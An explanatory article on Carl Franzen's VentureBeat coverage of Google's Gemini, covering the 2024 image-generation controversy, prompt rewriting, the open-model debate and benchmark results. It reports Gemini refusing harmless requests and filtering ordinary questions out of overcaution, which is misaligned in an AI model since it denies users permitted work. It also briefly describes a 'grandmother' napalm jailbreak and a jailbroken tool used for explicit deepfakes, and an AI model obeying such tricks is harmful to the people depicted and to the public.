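# Carl Franzen's reporting on Google Gemini and its image-generation controversy

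## The February 2024 Gemini image controversy and who reported it

Carl Franzen is the executive editor of VentureBeat, a technology news site, where he covers AI models. Gage (2026) profiled him in *Recipe Card* together with Michael Nuñez, the site's editorial director, who also covers AI models. VentureBeat describes its readers as technology leaders in mid-sized companies, including IT directors, product leaders, data scientists and security professionals.

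In February 2024, Franzen wrote about a controversy over Gemini, Google's AI chatbot. Users had asked it for pictures of America's Founding Fathers and German soldiers from the Second World War, and it had generated pictures of people of color. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people for about six months. Franzen later reported on newer Gemini models, including Gemini 3.

By then, "Gemini" referred to both a family of AI models and a chatbot. Google launched the models in December 2023, presenting them as a rival to GPT-4, the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Google's older chatbot, Bard, already ran on one of the new models. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini on February 8, 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). The pictures came from Imagen 2, a separate Google model that generates images from text.

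### From the launch to the return of people

Google added image generation to its Bard chatbot on February 1, 2024, a week before renaming it Gemini. The date comes from Google's *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024), a regional edition of the launch announcement. In the main edition, *Bard's latest updates*, Google offered the feature free, in English, in most countries. It promised guardrails against violent, offensive and sexually explicit pictures, and filters against pictures of named people. The announcement contained nothing about race or gender.

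Complaints spread quickly on X on Wednesday, February 21. Wolfe (2024), in the magazine Reason, reproduced a post from that day by an account called End Wokeness, showing Gemini's versions of the Founding Fathers, Vikings and the pope. *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), a Washington Post story carried by the Anchorage Daily News, described the pictures. A request for a portrait of a Founding Father had returned four men in colonial dress: a Native American in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man. The pope was an Indian woman in one picture and a Black man in another.

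Other users complained that Gemini would not draw white people at all. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, collected several such posts, including one from a user who had made a game of trying to get a picture of a Caucasian man and had not yet succeeded.

Google admitted the problem the same day. Jack Krawczyk, a senior director of product, wrote on X that Gemini was "offering inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and that the company was fixing them. He defended the aim behind the pictures, writing that open-ended requests would still produce a range of people, while historical ones needed further tuning. Google's press office issued a similar, shorter statement, calling the range "generally a good thing" that was "missing the mark here." Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over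 historically inaccurate images* (2024) dates both statements to that Wednesday.

Criticism continued. Elon Musk, who owns X and a competing AI company, posted a cartoon that night labeling Gemini and OpenAI "Woke Racist." On Thursday, February 22, the New York Post ran one of the pictures on its front page, and that morning Google announced that it would pause the generation of images of people and release an improved version "soon." The pause applied only to images of people, although some outlets reported in headlines that Google had halted the whole image tool.

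Nobody outside Google knows how common the faults were. People post screenshots of the strange results and not of the ordinary ones. Shortly before the pause, a Washington Post reporter tried six everyday requests, including ones for a teacher, an engineer and a handsome man, and got pictures of white people. In contrast, Casey Newton relayed an observation from the newsletter Stratechery, in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, that Gemini seemed to refuse every request for a picture of white men. The results may differ because the Post's reporter didn't specify race. Timing may matter too, since some users saw Google correcting the results during the controversy.

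On February 23, Prabhakar Raghavan, Google's senior vice president for knowledge and information, published an explanation and said the company was sorry the feature had not worked well. He promised extensive testing before Gemini generated pictures of people again.

Google had said the feature would return "soon", and announced its return six months later, on August 28, 2024. Axios covered the announcement that day in *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). According to Google's *New in Gemini*, pictures of people would return over the following days with a newer model, Imagen 3, as an early-access feature for paying customers, starting in English. Google still barred photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, pictures of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. It reported better evaluation sets and red-teaming exercises,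 in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but gave no figures on how often the new version handled historical requests correctly.

Free users waited longer to generate images of people. Li found the feature working on some free accounts in the United States but not others (*Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*). Ryan, summarizing the change for a news feed, dated it to February 2025, a year after the pause.

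### What went wrong

*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) describes two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably does not want players of a single ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and had begun refusing harmless requests that it mistook for sensitive ones.

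The faults look like opposites to a user, and both could occur with the same subject. Some people who asked for images of German soldiers of the Nazi period got a racially mixed army, while others got a refusal.

Developers tune image models to show a range of people because the models otherwise reproduce the stereotypes in their training pictures. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, critics noticed that a request for a CEO usually produced a white man. OpenAI responded in July 2022 with prompt rewriting, in which software changes the user's request before the image model receives it, for instance by adding "Black," "female" or "Asian." The user does not see the change. Prompt rewriting takes far less work than the alternatives, which are to filter billions of captioned pictures before training or to retrain the model late in its development.

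Two requests show how such a rule fails. (This is an illustration, not Google's code.) In the first, a user types "a person walking a dog." The software finds a person in the request but no ethnicity, picks a description from a list, and sends the image model "a South Asian person walking a dog." The picture fits the request because the user left the person's identity open.

Another user types "a German soldier in 1943." The prompt again mentions a person but no ethnicity, so the software applies the same rule and sends the image model "a South Asian German soldier in 1943," which the model draws. The rule only checks for missing words, so it can't detect that the army and the year had already settled most of what the soldier should look like.

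OpenAI's DALL-E 3 behaved like this when Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested it in March and April 2024 for *Rendering misrepresentation*. They could read the expanded prompts that the software wrote from their requests. When they asked for "a group of rich people," the expanded prompt began with "a diverse group," but when they asked for "rich people," it didn't mention diversity. The words "a group of" seemed to be the trigger. Even when the expanded prompt asked for a diverse group, slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety of skin tones.

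Gemini probably worked the same way, though this is an inference. Ars Technica wrote that Gemini "seems to do something similar," relying partly on an X user who claimed to have talked the chatbot into describing its own instructions. That is weak evidence, since chatbots make things up, including about themselves. The article's text is more tentative than its headline, which refers to "hidden AI diversity prompts." Newton treated the rewriting as a fact. His newsletter also advertised a podcast interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would discuss why Gemini rewrites prompts, but that wording is the newsletter's, not Hassabis's.

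Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team who in 2024 was chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was more careful. She gave the Washington Post two possible explanations. Google might be adding ethnic terms to prompts, perhaps at random and perhaps several at a time. Or it might be leaving the prompt alone, generating ten pictures, estimating the skin tone of the people in each, ranking those with darker-skinned people higher, and displaying the top four. Either method could have produced the Founding Fathers pictures. Google declined to answer the Post's questions. A day later Raghavan used the word "tuning", which could refer to either method or to a change in the model itself.

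Google confirmed only that it had deliberately tuned Gemini to show a range of people, that the tuning had no adequate exception for history, and that the model had grown too cautious. The day before Raghavan's statement, Newton had guessed that the refusal to depict white people was a bug and not a policy, and hoped that Google would say so. Raghavan more or less did, writing that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group. Screenshots cannot show what Google intended, so the only evidence on this point is its own statement.

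The growing caution is the less understood of the two faults, and Raghavan did not explain its cause. Newton attributed the refusals to prompt rewriting, but adding words to a prompt does not by itself stop the software from producing a picture. The rewritten prompt could have triggered a safety filter, a rule or classifier that blocks requests judged harmful, but no one has shown that this happened. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, thought the whole problem solvable but laborious. Like Newton, he was guessing from outside Google when he suspected that its staff had lacked the resources to do the work properly in the time available.

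An exception for history is also harder to write than it seems from the German soldier example. The viral request was for "a pope," with no name or century. The Catholic Church bars women from the office, so the image of the Indian woman was wrong. The image of the Black man was plausible, because in 2024 observers considered several Black cardinals from African countries possible successors to Pope Francis. A correct rule would have to let the pope's race vary but not his sex.

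Researchers have since built tests around this distinction. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) tests six language models and four image generators on objective questions, where the model should match the facts, and subjective ones, where it should show variety. A model that adds diversity everywhere loses points on the objective questions. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) introduces a benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks, that measures too much diversity as well as too little. Its summary of the Gemini case incorrectly dates the suspension to February 23 and attributes the problem to Imagen 3. Google announced the pause on February 22, and the model was Imagen 2.

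### Three stories at VentureBeat

VentureBeat covered the controversy in three stories. The archived pages show no bylines, but a news listing credits the story on the censorship debate to Carl Franzen, the one on the pause to Shubham Sharma and the one on the apology to Michael Nuñez.

Franzen's article came first. In VentureBeat's *Google Gemini's wokeness sparks debate over AI censorship*, he wrote that Google had released Gemma, a model that anyone can download and run, "today," which was February 21. He also placed Krawczyk's post "shortly before" publication, which points to the same Wednesday. He described users watching Google correct the pictures in real time, but he did not mention a pause because he published before there was one. His subject was the argument over how tightly companies should restrict their models.

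Sharma reported the pause for VentureBeat on February 22, writing that Google was suspending all generation of images of people. Sharma listed the examples then circulating, including Black popes, dark-skinned Vikings and an Asian version of Google's two founders. Sharma also reported that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Paul Graham had joined the critics, and warned that repeated failures would make it hard for Google to present Gemini as better than its competitors.

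Nuñez reported Raghavan's explanation in VentureBeat's *Google apologizes for ahistorical and inaccurate Gemini AI images*, and he was the harshest of the three. He argued that Google had rushed Gemini to market to compete with ChatGPT, that it needed more diverse AI teams, and that it had lost control of "both its AI and its messaging." He gave little support for these claims. He referred to earlier reports that ethics work at Google had stalled but didn't identify any, and he wrote that Gemini "regularly" produced non-white senators from the 1800s but gave no count.

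None of the three reporters described running their own tests. Sharma worked from screenshots and Krawczyk's posts, and Nuñez mostly from Raghavan's blog post. Franzen also had the screenshots, but he asked Google about its guardrails as well, and a spokesperson replied with the "missing the mark" statement. A line about Google promoting Gemini as comparable to GPT-4 appears almost word for word in both Franzen's and Sharma's stories, so a reader could not tell from the writing alone who wrote which.

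## Franzen's article on bias tuning and censorship

In his February 21, 2024 VentureBeat article, Franzen treated the Gemini images as part of a longer debate about how AI models should handle sensitive subjects. He concluded that no level of restriction would satisfy everyone, and that giving users control would cause its own harms. He published before Google had explained the fault, so he had little information about it.

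### The evidence

The screenshots, Krawczyk's post and the spokesperson's reply are enough to establish that the failure happened. A user can fake a screenshot or crop out part of a request, but Google admitted in both statements that there were inaccuracies and did not call any of the pictures fake.

The examples in Franzen's article do not establish how often Gemini generated inaccurate images. One of his subheadings describes Gemini as "readily generating inaccurate depictions of the past," but "readily" implies a frequency that he had no way of knowing. Measuring that frequency requires a benchmark like the one in *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*, which researchers published a year later.

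Even a few tests would have helped. In The Verge's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, Adi Robertson reported the results of typing the requests herself that day. Her request for the Founding Fathers produced groups of almost exclusively white men. Gemini would not generate Nazi-era German soldiers on her desktop computer, but a colleague using the mobile app got a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Another colleague could not get a picture of Vikings, but Robertson could. So the result of a request depended partly on who made it and on which device, and perhaps on the time of day.

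Franzen also could not tell from the pictures why Gemini drew them. Krawczyk promised to "further tune" the feature, which suggests only that Google had tuned it before. That week, some users probed the cause by ending requests with "with a sign that says." They reported that the signs in the pictures showed ethnic terms they had never typed. If the reports are accurate, those terms came from prompt rewriting.

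### From two complaints to one dilemma

Franzen first gave some background on Gemini, including an outside review that had rated it below OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. He then described two opposite complaints, that Gemini refused some requests and that it produced inaccurate pictures. For example, it showed Native Americans and darker-skinned people when users asked for Scandinavians and other Europeans of earlier centuries. He was right to list the complaints separately, since Raghavan blamed two different faults two days later.

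Some users blamed "wokeness," a term Franzen defined for readers. He wrote that African Americans coined "woke" for people conscious of lasting racial inequality, and that critics had lately turned it into a pejorative for overbearing political correctness and for organizations' performative efforts to seem welcoming. The definition is fair to both uses, but his opening is less neutral. He wrote there that the pictures appeared to be "pandering toward diversity," accepting the critics' account of Google's motive before attributing it to any critic.

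Franzen also described the people posting screenshots as tech workers, leaders and writers. Robertson, relying on Daily Dot reporting, wrote that right-wing figures had done most of the promoting. At least one account had used a coded antisemitic reference to assign blame.

Franzen acknowledged that darker-skinned people lived in Europe in earlier centuries as a small minority, but he found it odd that Gemini would choose them as the most illustrative examples. One picture of a Black man in medieval Europe need not be an error, but a set showing only Black men misleads people about what was typical. Other pictures were inaccurate even on their own. When Robertson asked for a US senator from the 1800s, she got what appeared to be three women of color and an Asian American man. No woman served in the Senate until 1922, and that senator was white.

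Krawczyk distinguished open-ended requests, such as one for a person walking a dog, from historical ones, which he said had "more nuance." He described the further tuning as part of the alignment process, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.

The distinction between historical and open-ended requests is sensible, but some of the requests that started the dispute don't clearly fit either category. According to Robertson, a former Google employee had asked for "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman" and got pictures of mostly or only women of color. Those requests are not historical, because they concern the present, but they are not fully open-ended either, because they specify a nationality. Robertson saw no single right answer for "an American woman", because Gemini had to represent a diverse group in a small batch of invented portraits. Franzen printed Krawczyk's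 statement in full and did not ask which category such requests belonged to.

Franzen's first precedent was from 2015, when the software engineer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labeled Black people in users' pictures as gorillas. He also cited Google's firing of James Damore in 2017, after Damore circulated a memo criticizing the company's diversity efforts and offering a biological explanation for the shortage of women in tech jobs. Franzen called that explanation erroneous "in my view," the only place in the article where he labels an opinion as his own. His last example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist and pro-Nazi messages after users goaded it. He wrote that Microsoft shut Tay down "less than a year later," which suggests it ran for months, but Microsoft withdrew it 16 hours after releasing it on March 23, 2016.

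The three cases have little in common. Damore's was a personnel dispute with no AI in it, and in Tay's the company had restricted its software too little. Franzen used them to suggest a motive: Google had set Gemini's guardrails to avoid another such scandal and had caused the opposite one. He hedged this with "apparent" and "seem," rightly, because neither of Google's statements mentions any of these episodes. He did not hedge when he wrote that Gemini was distorting history to appeal to modern sensibilities, which he said had inspired comparisons to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. (He dated the novel to 1948, when Orwell finished it. It appeared in 1949.)

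Franzen then turned from images to text. Users had long complained that OpenAI had "nerfed," or weakened, ChatGPT to keep it from giving harmful answers. Some got around the restrictions with tricks known as jailbreaks, such as asking for a napalm recipe that a grandmother supposedly used to recite at bedtime. Franzen concluded that companies can hardly please anyone, because centrists and liberals attack them when permissive models give racist and harmful answers, while centrists and conservatives attack them when constrained models avoid the truth.

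Not all of Gemini's faults came from too much restriction. Looser restrictions might have fixed the refusals, but they would not have fixed the racially mixed German army, because Gemini had not refused that request. It had put the wrong people in the picture, and Google could correct that without making Gemini more permissive. Franzen could have seen this if he had looked into how Gemini produced its images. He mentioned neither prompt rewriting nor the stereotypes in training pictures, and without them both complaints look like results of too much restriction.

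Treating the affair as a dispute about speech makes more sense for Gemini's refusals. When a company's software will not draw a famous protest, users can reasonably ask who decided that and on what grounds, and a technical explanation of the filter would not answer those questions. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, raised such a case.

### LeCun's argument for open models

Gemini had refused to generate a picture of a man in Tiananmen Square in 1989, the year the Chinese military crushed pro-democracy protests there. LeCun took this as evidence that society needs open-weight models (he and Franzen both call them "open source"), which anyone can download, run and restrict as they see fit. Franzen summarized the argument briefly, and the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, has the full version.

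LeCun began by claiming that better engineering cannot produce an unbiased system. Some facts are indisputable, he said, but much else is opinion, and people disagree about what counts as bias. A company that adjusts its model to satisfy one group will offend another. Democracies faced the same problem with the press and responded by keeping it free and diverse. He expected AI assistants to handle nearly all of people's interactions with the digital world, and he thought it dangerous for a few companies on the US West Coast to control them all.

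Training a large model from scratch costs so much that only a few companies can do it. LeCun proposed that some of them release their models so that others could fine-tune them (train them further) for their own purposes. He mentioned a project in India to make Meta's Llama 2 work in all 22 of the country's official languages, and another to give people in Senegal medical information in local languages.

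The argument is strongest on matters of opinion, but the race of German soldiers in 1943 is a matter of fact. LeCun partly conceded this when he said that a system pushed too far becomes non-factual, and gave Black Nazi soldiers as his example. Having ten assistants to choose from does not make any of them right about the soldiers, though it does help with the Tiananmen refusal, because people who run a model themselves can retrain it to answer or switch off a filter they find foolish.

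Meta's Imagine tool had also drawn people of color as Founding Fathers, according to a press report archived in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 645*, which covers the Gemini affair. Google had its own open-weight release in Gemma, which Franzen called "Gemini-class," though that overstates it. According to Platformer, Google released two Gemma models, 2B and 7B, which shared research with Gemini. The names give their sizes in billions of parameters, and both were small even then.

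LeCun has since left Meta but was still making the argument in 2026, as the French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported. By then Meta had become less open, and Chinese labs led in open-weight models. That is awkward for an argument that began with Tiananmen Square, because the Chinese government censors images of the protests. LeCun could answer that anyone can retrain a Chinese open-weight model, unlike Gemini.

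### Franzen's reply on deepfakes

Franzen objected that unrestricted, user-controlled models also let people make deepfakes, including explicit ones of celebrities and ordinary people. He cited lewd videos of the podcaster Bobbi Althoff, apparently AI-generated, that had spread on X the night before, and explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that had flooded the site in January. He also cited a racist picture, shared by users, of brown-skinned men in turbans gawking at a blonde woman on a bus.

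None of Franzen's three examples supports his contrast between open and restricted models. He named no tool for the Althoff videos or the bus picture. He named Microsoft Designer, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3, for the Swift images, but that is a restricted commercial product. Franzen noticed this, since he added "no less" and remarked that someone had apparently jailbroken the tool, but he kept the example.

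A weaker version of his point is still true. People also make deepfakes with restricted tools, but the company that runs such a tool can respond, as Microsoft did by changing Designer after the Swift images spread. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies. The advantage depends on the company's willingness to act. Musk's AI company runs its chatbot Grok itself, yet since 2025 users have used it to alter photographs of real people, including minors, to show them in bikinis or sexually suggestive scenes.

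On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun accepted that open models need some limits, as free speech does. He wanted every system to have a minimum set of guardrails, with each community adding its own. But he relied on a design that nobody had yet built at scale to guarantee those guardrails. In that design, a system works out each answer to satisfy fixed objectives. He did not say what would stop a user from removing those objectives.

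### Culture, customers and stereotypes

Other writers were less interested in how much a model should restrict its users than in why Google had made these pictures. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, changed his explanation within a week. On February 21 he accused Google of being so afraid of bad press that it was inventing realities and giving up its mission to organize the world's information. Then users began posting Gemini's text answers. It would not help promote meat or sell a goldfish, and it did not give a clear answer when asked whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality had caused more harm. Thompson thought that the answers consistently expressed a political viewpoint, and that a timid company would not express one.

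So he blamed Google's culture, by which he meant assumptions so basic that people in an organization no longer question them. He compared Google to Microsoft, whose employees once paraded a mock hearse for the iPhone to celebrate finishing Windows Phone 7. Years of dominance in search, he argued, had likewise let people at Google believe they had a right, and even an obligation, to tell users what to think. He called for Google to remove employees with a political agenda and the managers who had indulged them, up to and including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

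Thompson had no evidence about who had made the decisions on Gemini. He pointed to a leaked video of a staff meeting at which Google executives expressed dismay at the 2016 election result. The video gave some indication of their politics, but it didn't show how anyone tuned an image feature more than seven years later. When Fridman put a similar theory to LeCun, LeCun said the designers' politics were not the issue. He argued that a big company cannot risk offending too many customers, so it plays safe and can easily overdo it. This is close to the explanation that Thompson had abandoned. LeCun worked for such a company, so he had some knowledge of the matter but also a reason to prefer this answer. Still, he and Thompson both wanted open models to flourish as a remedy.

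Robertson began with the bias of uncorrected image models. In a 2023 Washington Post investigation, requests for "a productive person" had produced only white people, nearly all of them men, while "a person at social services" had produced only people who looked nonwhite. She found it plausible that Google was trying to correct this. Her objection to Gemini's images also differed from Franzen's. The nineteenth-century Senate had no women because the country excluded them, and pictures of diverse senators, she wrote, end up "erasing a real history of race and gender discrimination." People who care about diversity have good reason to object on those grounds. Franzen's dilemma omits this possibility, since he expected only centrists and conservatives to attack a constrained model for being ahistorical.

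Casey Newton, writing in Platformer a day after Franzen, covered both the speech dispute and the prompt rewriting behind the images. Like Franzen, he saw danger on both sides. He thought chatbots were too censorious for adults, and he feared that frustrated users would turn to something worse. The right-wing platform Gab had just launched 91 chatbots with instructions to deny the Holocaust. Because Newton had explained prompt rewriting, he could propose remedies other than looser rules. He wrote that developers could train their models on more varied pictures, noting that Adobe had paid photographers to shoot thousands of photos for its Firefly image generator. Developers could also personalize the chatbot. Gemini's answers at the time took no account of a user's location or gender, even where Google knew them, and users who wanted pictures of a particular group could not set that preference.

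## Outside tests and Google's competitive position

In December 2023 VentureBeat mocked Google for releasing a model worse than the one behind OpenAI's free chatbot. Two years later Franzen reported in VentureBeat that Google had overtaken every rival. Both judgments relied on outside tests, as did one about coding in between, but the tests measured quite different things.

### The comparison with GPT-3.5

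VentureBeat published the first article on December 19, 2023, thirteen days after Google announced Gemini. AIPressRoom reposted it without a byline as *Google Gemini is not even as good as GPT-3.5 Turbo* (2023). The article opened with the question of whether Google would ever get an AI release right on the first try, and referred to the staged demo video that had accompanied the launch.

The article reported on a study from Carnegie Mellon University and the company BerriAI, *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023). The study compared Gemini Pro, the best Gemini model then open to the public, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo and with Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The researchers used ten datasets and gave every model the same prompts. Gemini Pro did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo on all the English-language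 tasks and much worse than GPT-4 Turbo.

The scores below come from the December 27 revision. They are percentages, except for the translation score, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Test | Task | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 65.22 | 67.75 | 80.48 | 68.81 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning problems | 67.53 | 71.02 | 83.90 | 60.76 |
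| GSM8K | Grade-school math problems | 76.42 | 78.01 | 92.72 | 71.65 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 59.76 | 74.39 | 76.83 | 45.12 |
| WebArena | Errands on simulated websites | 7.12 | 8.87 | 14.90 | 1.39 |
| FLORES, all 20 languages | Translation from English | 21.68 | 40.00 | 48.24 | 30.27 |
| FLORES, 8 languages Gemini mostly did not block | Translation from English | 53.31 | 52.43 | 54.00 | 40.97 |

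On multiple-choice questions, Gemini Pro picked the last option, D, far too often, which made the researchers suspect that Google had not trained it much on that format. Its accuracy fell on math problems whose answers had more digits. After a hint that some WebArena tasks might be impossible, it declared more than 80% of the tasks impossible, compared with 48% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, although only 4.4% were. It did beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on some of the problems that needed the longest chains of reasoning.

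Google's safety filters also stopped Gemini Pro from answering some questions. With the filters on, it responded to 85% of the MMLU questions about moral scenarios and only 28% of those about human sexuality. These rates show that Google's filtering was already overcautious before the image controversy.

Filtering does not seem to have been the main reason for the low scores, though. The first version of the study, which VentureBeat reported, counted unanswered questions as wrong, and Gemini Pro scored 64.12 on MMLU. Akter and colleagues switched the filters off for the revision, and the score rose by about one point, still 2.5 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Even in the revised translation results, Gemini Pro blocked more than half of its responses in 12 of the 20 languages, mostly those with fewer training resources. The researchers concluded that it beat both OpenAI models in the other eight,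 but it did so in only five, and GPT-4 Turbo had the higher average.

In the first version, Gemini Pro beat Mixtral on every task. AIPressRoom's repost shows that VentureBeat called this a "bright spot" because Google was at least ahead of the best open model. In the revised results, Mixtral was ahead on MMLU and a few other tests. VentureBeat had also described MMLU as 57 questions, when it has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. On a 57-question test, Gemini Pro's original deficit would have been only two questions.

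After the article appeared, a Google spokesperson replied by citing the company's own technical paper, in which Gemini Pro beat GPT-3.5. The larger Gemini Ultra, due in early 2024, scored 90.04% on MMLU in the same paper, above the previous record of 86.4%. The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT, says study* compared Google's MMLU scores for Gemini Pro with the study's. Google reported 71.8, and 79.13 when the model reasoned step by step, while the study's first version reported 64.1 and 60.6 respectively.

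Differences in method explain some of these gaps, though The Decoder called their origin unclear. Google had the model answer each question several times and chose among the answers by their consistency. Because repeated sampling costs much more, Akter and colleagues took a single answer, which is closer to what an ordinary user gets. They also found that every model's scores changed with the wording of the prompt.

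In its reply, Google warned about benchmarks in general. A hundred extra training steps on website extracts related to HellaSwag, a popular test, had raised Gemini Pro's score on it to 89.6%. A model can therefore improve on a test because its training data resembled the test. This problem remains when outsiders run the test, and Akter and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured it.

### Whether the study prompted better models

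In his February 2024 VentureBeat article on the image controversy, Franzen wrote that the poor result in this study had prompted Google to release Gemini Advanced and Gemini 1.5 and to retire Bard.

The study could not have prompted Gemini Advanced, a paid version of the chatbot that ran on Gemini Ultra. Google had said on December 6, 2023, before the researchers ran any tests, that Ultra would arrive early the next year. Lee (2023) mentioned the same schedule in his newsletter on December 18, and Google repeated it in its reply in VentureBeat's article. The case of Gemini 1.5 is less clear, but Franzen offered no evidence that the study had anything to do with it or with the end of Bard.

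Ultra's high benchmark scores did not settle whether Google had caught up. The newsletter Understanding AI tried the new Gemini Advanced by hand because "benchmarks can be gamed." Its article *Gemini Advanced is not that advanced* reported that the product could do most of what ChatGPT did, but that ChatGPT was better in a number of cases.

### The coding title of May 2025

VentureBeat's verdict had reversed by May 6, 2025, when Google released an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an article archived without a byline, VentureBeat (2025) announced "a new king on the throne of AI coding models." In the next paragraph, it more cautiously put Google ahead on "at least one important coding benchmark," the only benchmark in the article.

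That benchmark was WebDev Arena, where people compare web apps that two models have built and vote for the better one. LMArena's *WebDev Arena* describes how the site turns votes into scores. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses, much as Elo ratings do in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the predicted chance that voters prefer model A to model B is

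$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two scores. VentureBeat gave the new Gemini 1499.95 points and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the previous leader, 1377.10. By the formula, voters would choose Gemini's app about 67% of the time. This is a clear lead, but Claude would still win one comparison in three.

The size of the improvement is in doubt. VentureBeat subtracted the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's score and got a 221-point jump, while Google's *Build rich, interactive web apps with an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro* reported 147. A 147-point gap means voters would prefer the new version to the old one 70% of the time, and a 221-point gap means 78%. Later scores suggest that VentureBeat's number was too high. According to *Google previews upgraded Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting coding gains*, the next preview gained 35 points to reach 1443, so the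 May version was at about 1408 by then. Arena scores change as votes come in, and VentureBeat didn't report the number of votes or a margin of error.

Even a secure first place on WebDev Arena would not have justified the title, because people there judge whether a new web app looks good and works, while much of a programmer's job is changing existing code, often in a large project. The article did cite developers who had used Gemini for such work. Silas Alberti of the coding company Cognition, for instance, said it had completed a complex reorganization of a server's routing system that no earlier model had managed.

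VentureBeat collected these endorsements under the heading "Already winning rave reviews." At least one came from Google's own announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025). That endorsement praised the model's balance of capability and speed, and VentureBeat attributed it to the president of Replit, a coding platform. Cursor, whose chief executive also praised the model, had already built it into its product.

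### Gemini 3 and the claim to first place

Franzen (2025) covered the launch of Gemini 3 at length for VentureBeat on November 18, 2025, in *Google unveils Gemini 3 claiming the lead in math, science, multimodal*. He quoted a Google DeepMind researcher who called the model the best in the world "by a crazy wide margin," then reported two independent results.

The stronger of the two came from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. It gave Gemini 3 Pro 73 points, the highest score of any model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 60 and ranked ninth, behind models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot and MiniMax. Artificial Analysis wrote that Google had the most intelligent model for the first time. The Carnegie Mellon study, by contrast, put Google behind OpenAI.

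The other result came from LMArena's text leaderboard, where Gemini 3 Pro entered at 1501, becoming the first model to pass 1500. The "thinking" version of xAI's Grok 4.1, which was only hours old, was second at 1484, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1451. Under the rating formula, voters would prefer Gemini 3 Pro to Grok about 52% of the time and to Gemini 2.5 Pro about 57% of the time, a much smaller lead than the ranking suggests.

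Franzen handled this result with more care than VentureBeat had shown in May. He told readers that the score was preliminary, that it rested on votes cast before the release, and that it covered text only, so Gemini 3 Pro was not necessarily the best model at everything. (He also reported that LMArena had ranked it first in vision, coding and web development, on separate leaderboards.)

Most of the other numbers in the article are Google's. Franzen labeled them as the company's disclosures and credited the charts to it, and his headline has Google "claiming" the lead. The gains over Gemini 2.5 Pro were large:

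- On ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles in which a model must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, the score rose from 4.9% to 31.1%.
- On MathArena Apex, a set of hard math problems, it rose from 0.5% to 23.4%.
- On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to existing software, it rose from 59.6% to 76.2%.
- On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find its way around a computer screen, it rose from 11.4% to 72.7%.

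Nearly all these comparisons are with Google's previous model, so they show eight months of progress at Google without establishing that it had passed OpenAI or Anthropic. ARC-AGI-2 is a partial exception, because Franzen added that earlier frontier models, which he did not name, typically scored between the mid-teens and the low twenties.

He made a stronger claim about Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on a problem. He wrote that its score of 45.1% on the same puzzles suggested its "architecture" was particularly good at forming, checking and revising hypotheses. A single score cannot support that claim, because extra computing time could produce the same gain. Google had also told reporters little about the design beyond saying that the model could weigh several hypotheses in parallel.

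Before the launch, users on X shared what looked like a benchmark table from an internal model card, a document describing a model's abilities and limits. Google's official table matched it exactly. Franzen rightly took the match as proof that the leak was genuine, but it didn't show that the scores were accurate, since both tables came from Google.

### Price and reach

Franzen also reported the new model's price. Google charged developers $2 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) for input and $12 for output. Franzen mistakenly wrote that the input price "doubles to $2" for prompts above 200,000 tokens, but his table gives the correct figure of $4 and lists output at $18.

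The table ranks models by the sum of their input and output prices. Gemini 3 Pro's total is $14. xAI's Grok 4 is higher at $18, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are each $11.25, and two Chinese models, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3, are each $4.25. He concluded that Google's price was in the "mid-high range" and might slow adoption, because American startups were increasingly choosing cheap Chinese models.

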